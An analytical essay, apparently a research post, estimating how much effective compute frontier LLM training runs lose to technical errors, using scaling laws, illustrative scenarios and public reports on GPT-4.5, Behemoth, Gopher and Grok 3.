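Such decisions can be as expensive as a crash. Leaving 100,000 GPUs idle for two weeks would cost $50 million to $100 million at the prices Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4.5. A pause usually costs less than that, because the company can use the chips to serve customers or run other experiments. If the company discards a run, it loses all the compute used for it, just as if a bug had ruined the run. But these cases don't belong in an estimate of how often runs fail technically, because neither loss shows that the company's engineers can't train large models efficiently.

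### How far to trust the public record

The number of articles about a failure is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Dozens of outlets covered Behemoth's delays, but the main facts come from the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times. Everything reported about DeepSeek's attempt to train a model on Huawei chips comes from one Financial Times article. In May 2026, Dwarkesh Patel repeated a rumour that expert-choice routing had harmed Llama 4. SemiAnalysis had published the same explanation ten months earlier, so his source may have read it rather than known it first-hand.

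Most of the people who talk about these runs also have something to gain. Chen was launching a product. SemiAnalysis sells research to investors, who have reason to pay for a dramatic account of who is ahead. Rival companies also benefit, since a researcher who believes a competitor's runs are failing is easier to hire. Recruits can be worth a lot to these companies: in 2025, Meta was typically offering those joining its new lab $200 million over four years. None of the stories about GPT-4.5, Behemoth or R2 has been traced to a rival, but because their sources are unnamed, nobody outside the newsroom can rule out that a rival was involved.

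OpenAI's staff estimated that when something in the GPT-4.5 run looked really bad, it turned out to be fine about half the time. An engineer could therefore have honestly told a friend that the run was in trouble, and so started a false rumour that the model was ruined.

Companies' silence, on the other hand, makes bad runs look rarer than they are. Suppose that one large run in five goes badly, and that companies describe nine in ten of their good runs but only one in ten of their bad ones. Out of 100 runs, the public would hear of 72 good ones and 2 bad ones, so bad runs would make up less than 3% of the published runs instead of 20%. Companies can also abandon a run before anyone outside has heard of it. Behemoth's failure became public partly because Meta had announced the model before it was ready.

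A model can disappoint without a technical error, though outsiders tend to infer one. The company may have promised too much, or a competitor may have found a better method. Suppose again that a fifth of runs contain a serious error, that 80% of those lead to a disappointing model, and that 40% of the sound runs do too. The chance that a disappointing model came from a run with a serious error is then one in three. That is higher than the one in five for all runs, but an error is still the less likely explanation.

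Prices and withdrawal dates are relatively reliable evidence because they are public, and a company's admission of a problem is more credible than its claim of success. GPT-4.5's slow start is therefore better established than its predicted loss or its contaminated test. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing the loss it forecast before the run, the loss it measured at the end and the total GPU-hours, as Reflection did for Beam.

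## How much effective compute the errors can cost

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much effective compute full-size training runs lose to errors. Outsiders can't calculate the loss for GPT-4.5 because OpenAI hasn't released the necessary figures. Ceramic AI's *The yield rate of large training clusters* lists failed runs and clusters left idle for days among the things that lower a cluster's "yield". Outsiders can only estimate the total loss from assumed numbers and check the result against a few known cases.

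### What to compare a bad run with

A fairer baseline for measuring waste than the chips' peak speed is a well-executed run of the same model on the same chips with the same budget. Measuring against peak speed would overstate the waste, because no company trains at that speed.

Compared with that baseline, a run can lose time, speed or model quality. The losses multiply:

$$F = \frac{\text{good goodput}}{\text{actual goodput}} \times \frac{\text{good MFU}}{\text{actual MFU}} \times Q$$

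$F$ is the factor by which the run's effective compute falls short, and $Q$ is the part of $F$ that comes from a worse model. A run that lost half its time will miss its original forecast even if the training was flawless. To avoid counting that lost time again in $Q$, we have to compare the final loss with the forecast for the arithmetic that the run actually did.

A dense model's MFU is not a fair standard for a mixture of experts such as Beam, and comparing MFU between chips can be just as misleading. For example, an old chip with a peak of 1,000 TFLOP/s running at 40% MFU does 400 TFLOP/s of useful work, while a new chip with a peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s running at 25% does 625. Switching to the new chip lowers MFU but makes training 56% faster. An MFU of 25% counts as a loss only if the same model on the same chips could have reached a higher MFU.

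### From a higher loss to wasted compute

Converting a higher loss into compute requires a scaling law. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and fitted the formula

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens and $E$ the floor. The other two terms together make up the reducible loss.

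With a fixed budget $C = 6ND$, a larger model means fewer tokens. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best split:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad N \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

At this split the two terms stay in a fixed proportion, so the whole reducible loss falls as one power of compute:

$$L - E \propto C^{-b}, \qquad b = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

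Now suppose a run's reducible loss is $x$% higher than it should be. A sound run would have reached the same loss with less compute, and the ratio between the two amounts is

$$Q = \left(1 + \frac{x}{100}\right)^{1/b}$$

Because $b$ is small, $1/b$ is large, and a small error in the loss turns into a large waste of compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues' fit gives $b \approx 0.155$. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a figure in Hoffmann's paper, refitted the formula, and got a clearly better fit with $b \approx 0.178$. The original team confirmed that its fitting software had stopped too early. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fixes $b$ at 1/6, between the two estimates, and also matches the data closely.

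Other data give lower exponents. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports 0.093 for its own small models, and cites an earlier study that found 0.092 to 0.106. The table shows how much this matters:

| Reducible loss too high by | $b = 0.178$ | $b = 0.155$ | $b = 0.093$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.12× | 1.14× | 1.24× |
| 5% | 1.3× | 1.4× | 1.7× |
| 10% | 1.7× | 1.9× | 2.8× |
| 20% | 2.8× | 3.2× | 7.1× |

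A company can measure $b$ with its own scaling ladder, but outsiders have to guess it, and an error in that guess matters more than the statistical error in any one fit.

The percentages apply only to the reducible loss, which is a small part of the total. For Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their law, Besiroglu and colleagues' formula gives a total loss of 1.974, of which 0.157 is reducible. A 10% increase in the reducible loss therefore raises the total by 0.016, or less than 1%.

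That makes the result sensitive to the floor, which has a standard error of 0.03 in the same fit, about twice the gap of 0.016. If the floor is 1.76, as in *Neural Scaling Universality*, instead of 1.82, the gap is 7% of the reducible loss and the estimated waste is 1.5× instead of 1.7×. Leaving out the floor altogether causes a larger error. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that this changed the exponent for one family of models by a factor of nearly two. Halving the exponent would square the estimated waste, from 1.7× to 2.9×.

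The conversion also assumes that the training data stays the same. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) says that clear scaling laws exist only for the validation loss on a fixed mix of data, so a company that changes its data between the ladder and the full run can't use the formula to compare them. The curve also becomes less reliable as the gap in compute grows. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found this when it fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to their smaller runs and used it to predict the larger ones.

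### What the wrong model size cost Gopher

One large mistake is documented well enough to try estimating how much effective compute it wasted. DeepMind trained Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, on only 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues then used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on the knowledge test MMLU, over seven points more than Gopher.

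A model with Chinchilla's ratio of training tokens to parameters could have matched Gopher's loss with about $2.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, according to Besiroglu and colleagues' formula. Gopher used about twice that. Under the original Chinchilla formula, Gopher used 2.8 times the compute it needed. Both figures isolate the effect of model size, since the formula's only inputs are the numbers of parameters and training tokens.

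Gopher's mistake came from an earlier scaling rule, and its hardware and code may have had no faults. For every tenfold increase in compute, the rule recommended making a model 5.5 times as large but using only 1.8 times as many tokens. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that correcting the rule increased effective compute 3.7-fold at 2023 compute levels. The old and corrected rules gave similar results in small models, so the error grew with compute budgets.

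### Mild, serious and severe losses

The scenarios below are illustrations, not estimates of how often such runs happen. In each, a well-executed run would have had 95% goodput and 40% MFU and met its loss forecast. The calculation uses $b = 0.155$.

| | Mild | Serious | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodput | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| MFU | 36% | 25% | 20% |
| Reducible loss above forecast | 2% | 10% | 20% |
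| Lost time | 1.06× | 1.23× | 1.58× |
| Lost speed | 1.11× | 1.60× | 2.00× |
| Lost quality | 1.14× | 1.85× | 3.25× |
| **Total loss factor** | **1.3×** | **3.7×** | **10×** |

With Besiroglu and colleagues' exponent, the totals are 1.3×, 3.4× and 8.8×. With an exponent of 0.093, the serious case would be 5.5×.

Each number in the serious scenario is plausible on its own. Beam's goodput was 77%, and the seed bug in SmolLM3 would have reduced effective compute by about 1.7× if Hugging Face had not caught it, close to the 1.85× assumed here for quality. An MFU of 25% is below the level at which engineers should start looking for a fault in a dense model. How often all three problems occur in one run is less certain. Beam, for example, had low goodput, but its loss matched the forecast.

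Reduced quality accounts for nearly half of the serious loss on a logarithmic scale, and it would not appear on any chart of chip activity. The severe case requires a run to have the equivalent of two uncorrected SmolLM3 bugs and to spend 40% of its time not training. A company would probably stop such a run before it finished.

If a training run cost $390 million, the estimated cost of GPT-4.5, a serious loss of effective compute would leave the company with a model that a well-executed run could have produced for about $107 million.

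### How many months that is

A loss factor $F$ can also be expressed as time. If better methods multiply effective compute by $g$ each year, the loss equals

$$12 \times \frac{\ln F}{\ln g}\ \text{months}$$

of progress. With $g = 3$, the mild scenario costs about three months, the serious one 14 and the severe one 25.

Estimates of how fast methods improve differ widely. Epoch AI's figure of 3× a year is for the fall in compute needed to reach a given loss. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates 2.1× a year for 2012 to 2023. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?*, guesses that progress has recently been somewhat slower than 3× on loss alone but about 4.5× on useful tasks, mainly because of reinforcement learning and better data. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* gives a best guess of 6.3×. A review in Epoch AI's newsletter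 gives 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

At the other extreme, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that improvements to the core learning algorithm have added only about 30% a year since 2018, excluding the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and the correction of the scaling rule. Its author admits to having no experience training language models.

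| Progress per year | Months lost in the serious scenario |
|---|---|
| 1.3× | 59 |
| 2.1× | 21 |
| 3× | 14 |
| 4.5× | 10 |
| 10× | 7 |

The rates differ partly because they measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds about 3× a year, but it measures the falling price of using models, so it supports Epoch AI's figure for training less than the match suggests. The factor in the serious scenario comes from pretraining loss, so the rates to compare it with are those for pretraining loss, 2.1× to 3× a year. At those rates, the loss is equivalent to 14 to 21 months of progress.

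Those months are a unit of measurement, not an estimate of how long a company would take to catch up. Some of the progress appears only when compute grows too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the gains it could account for (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes that help more at larger scale. Better data is another large part of the progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) tested model designs and training text from 2019 to 2025. Read naively, their result implies that most of the progress came from data.

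If a company's training compute grows fivefold a year as it buys more chips, and its methods improve threefold a year, its effective compute grows 15-fold a year. At that rate, it makes up a 3.7-fold loss in less than six months. A company that loses this much on one run therefore falls roughly half a year behind an equally well-funded rival, as long as it doesn't repeat the errors.

### When a company abandons the run

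The formula does not apply to an abandoned run, which produces no model. The loss is then the compute used and the delay.

For the richest companies, the wasted compute is the smaller part of the loss. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If a company with that budget threw away a $1 billion run, it would lose 2.5% of a year's spending. At that growth rate, its spending rises by 2.5% in about a week.

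The delay does more harm. If a company gives up on day 60 of a 100-day run and needs another 30 days to find the fault, its model comes out three months late. At a growth rate of 15-fold a year, effective compute nearly doubles in that time. The company recovers some of that lost ground because the second attempt can use methods that improved during the delay, which are worth about 1.3×.

A smaller company is in a much worse position. If one run uses a quarter of its compute for the year, the company has to either give up most of its experiments to try again or delay the second attempt.

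### GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 against the trend

*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* makes a reasonable attempt to detect such losses in a released model, GPT-4.5. It fits a trend of benchmark performance against pretraining compute to eight Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, which Meta released within eight months. GPT-4.5's results roughly match the trend when it is extended to ten times GPT-4's compute, or about $2.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, and are if anything slightly better.

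This is evidence against a severe loss of quality, but the test can't detect lost time or speed because it compares the model's quality with the amount of arithmetic used to train it. GPT-4.5 would still be on the line if OpenAI had taken twice as long as planned to do that arithmetic.

It could also miss a moderate loss of quality. The line reflects Meta's methods, and if OpenAI's were twice as efficient, GPT-4.5 could have lost half its effective compute to errors without falling below the line. Benchmarks are too coarse to show whether this happened. If a score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, the loss of quality in the serious scenario lowers it by only 2.7 points, and a different choice of benchmarks could easily hide a drop that small.

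Grok 3, which xAI released in early 2025, was the other very large pretraining run of that period. Greenblatt thought neither it nor GPT-4.5 seemed *that* much better than models trained with far less compute, though GPT-4.5 clearly improved on other OpenAI models in many respects. He suggested several explanations for Grok 3 that don't involve an accident: xAI probably had worse methods than its rivals, public reports may have overstated the compute, and the model was probably smaller than the best size for its compute budget.

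Besiroglu and colleagues' formula implies that a model half the best size, trained on twice as many tokens, loses a factor of about 1.2 in effective compute. At a quarter of the best size, the factor is 1.9, as much as the serious scenario loses to poor quality. A company may still choose a smaller model deliberately, because it is cheaper to run and easier to train with reinforcement learning. Someone who looked only at Grok 3's compute and benchmark scores could mistake this choice for a failed training run.

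So the public record is compatible with anything from no loss of quality to a serious loss in either model. It contains even less information about time and speed, except for the OpenAI staff's own account of GPT-4.5's slow start.

### Why the real losses may be smaller

**Engineers fix many problems during the run.** The scenarios use averages for the whole run, which a slow start like GPT-4.5's lowers only modestly. A run that spends the first quarter of its time at a fifth of its later speed still averages 80% of that speed, a loss of 1.25×. A fault that lowers the model's quality can do more lasting harm, because training continues from the damaged parameters.

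Finding an error can also save money on later runs. A bug that cuts the effective compute of a $390 million run by a factor of 1.7 wastes about $160 million. If the bug would otherwise have stayed in the code for a run five times as large, finding it saves about $800 million, so part of the original loss is better seen as an expensive test. This argument depends on the same fault threatening the next run, but *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs* predicts that each new scale will bring new faults.

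Errors can overlap, so the effects of several design mistakes shouldn't be multiplied together the way time, speed and quality can be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes a set of improvements that would have raised efficiency 21.7-fold if their separate effects had multiplied, but together raised it 7.9-fold. Several mistakes in one run may overlap in the same way, which would make it harder for small bugs to add up to the severe scenario's loss of quality.

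Shared causes have the opposite effect, because they make serious problems more likely to occur together. Suppose lost time, lost speed and lost quality each become serious in one run out of five. If they are independent, all three coincide in fewer than 1% of runs. Now suppose a fifth of runs are rushed launches on new hardware, and each problem has a 60% chance of occurring in those runs and a 10% chance in the rest. Each problem is as common as before, but all three coincide in about 4% of runs. New clusters and fast-growing teams are plausible shared causes, so the estimate that assumes independence is probably too low.

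The conversion from loss to compute doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where a bad recipe can lower the best performance a model can reach, however much compute is used. Beam's reinforcement learning used more than twice as many GPU-hours as its pretraining. For a company with a similar split, a 3.7-fold loss of effective compute in pretraining would directly affect less than a third of the GPU-hours, though the weaker starting model would also limit everything built on it.

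### What better execution would mean for forecasts

Suppose a company goes from serious efficiency losses to mild ones within a year. Its effective compute grows 41-fold instead of 15-fold, an extra factor of 2.7. To outsiders, this could look like a breakthrough in methods. The next year, growth falls back to 15-fold, because the company can recover the lost efficiency only once. A forecaster who extended the 41-fold growth for another year would overestimate the company's effective compute by a factor of 2.7.

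Forecasters can also easily count a recovery in chip utilisation twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a company whose utilisation falls from 60% to 40% when it buys more chips, then returns to 60% after much clever engineering. The company may call this a 1.5-fold improvement in its methods. But if a forecaster has already assumed 60% utilisation for the new chips, adding this improvement would count the same 1.5-fold gain again.

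Past trends in effective compute already include the losses from errors in past runs. If companies keep losing about the same factor in each run, forecasts based on those trends need no correction, because a constant loss lowers the level of effective compute but not its growth rate. Forecasts should change only if the losses are growing or shrinking. Larger clusters and newer chips could increase the losses, and better tools could reduce them, but nobody has published a series of runs from one company that would show which is happening.

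Recovering lost efficiency should also matter less for the world's best model than for any one company's. If three companies each have an independent one-in-three chance of a serious loss, all three will suffer one only about 4% of the time. Otherwise, at least one company avoids a serious loss, and the world's best model already reflects that. The exception is when the same problem affects every company at once, for example because a new generation of chips is not yet ready for large runs.
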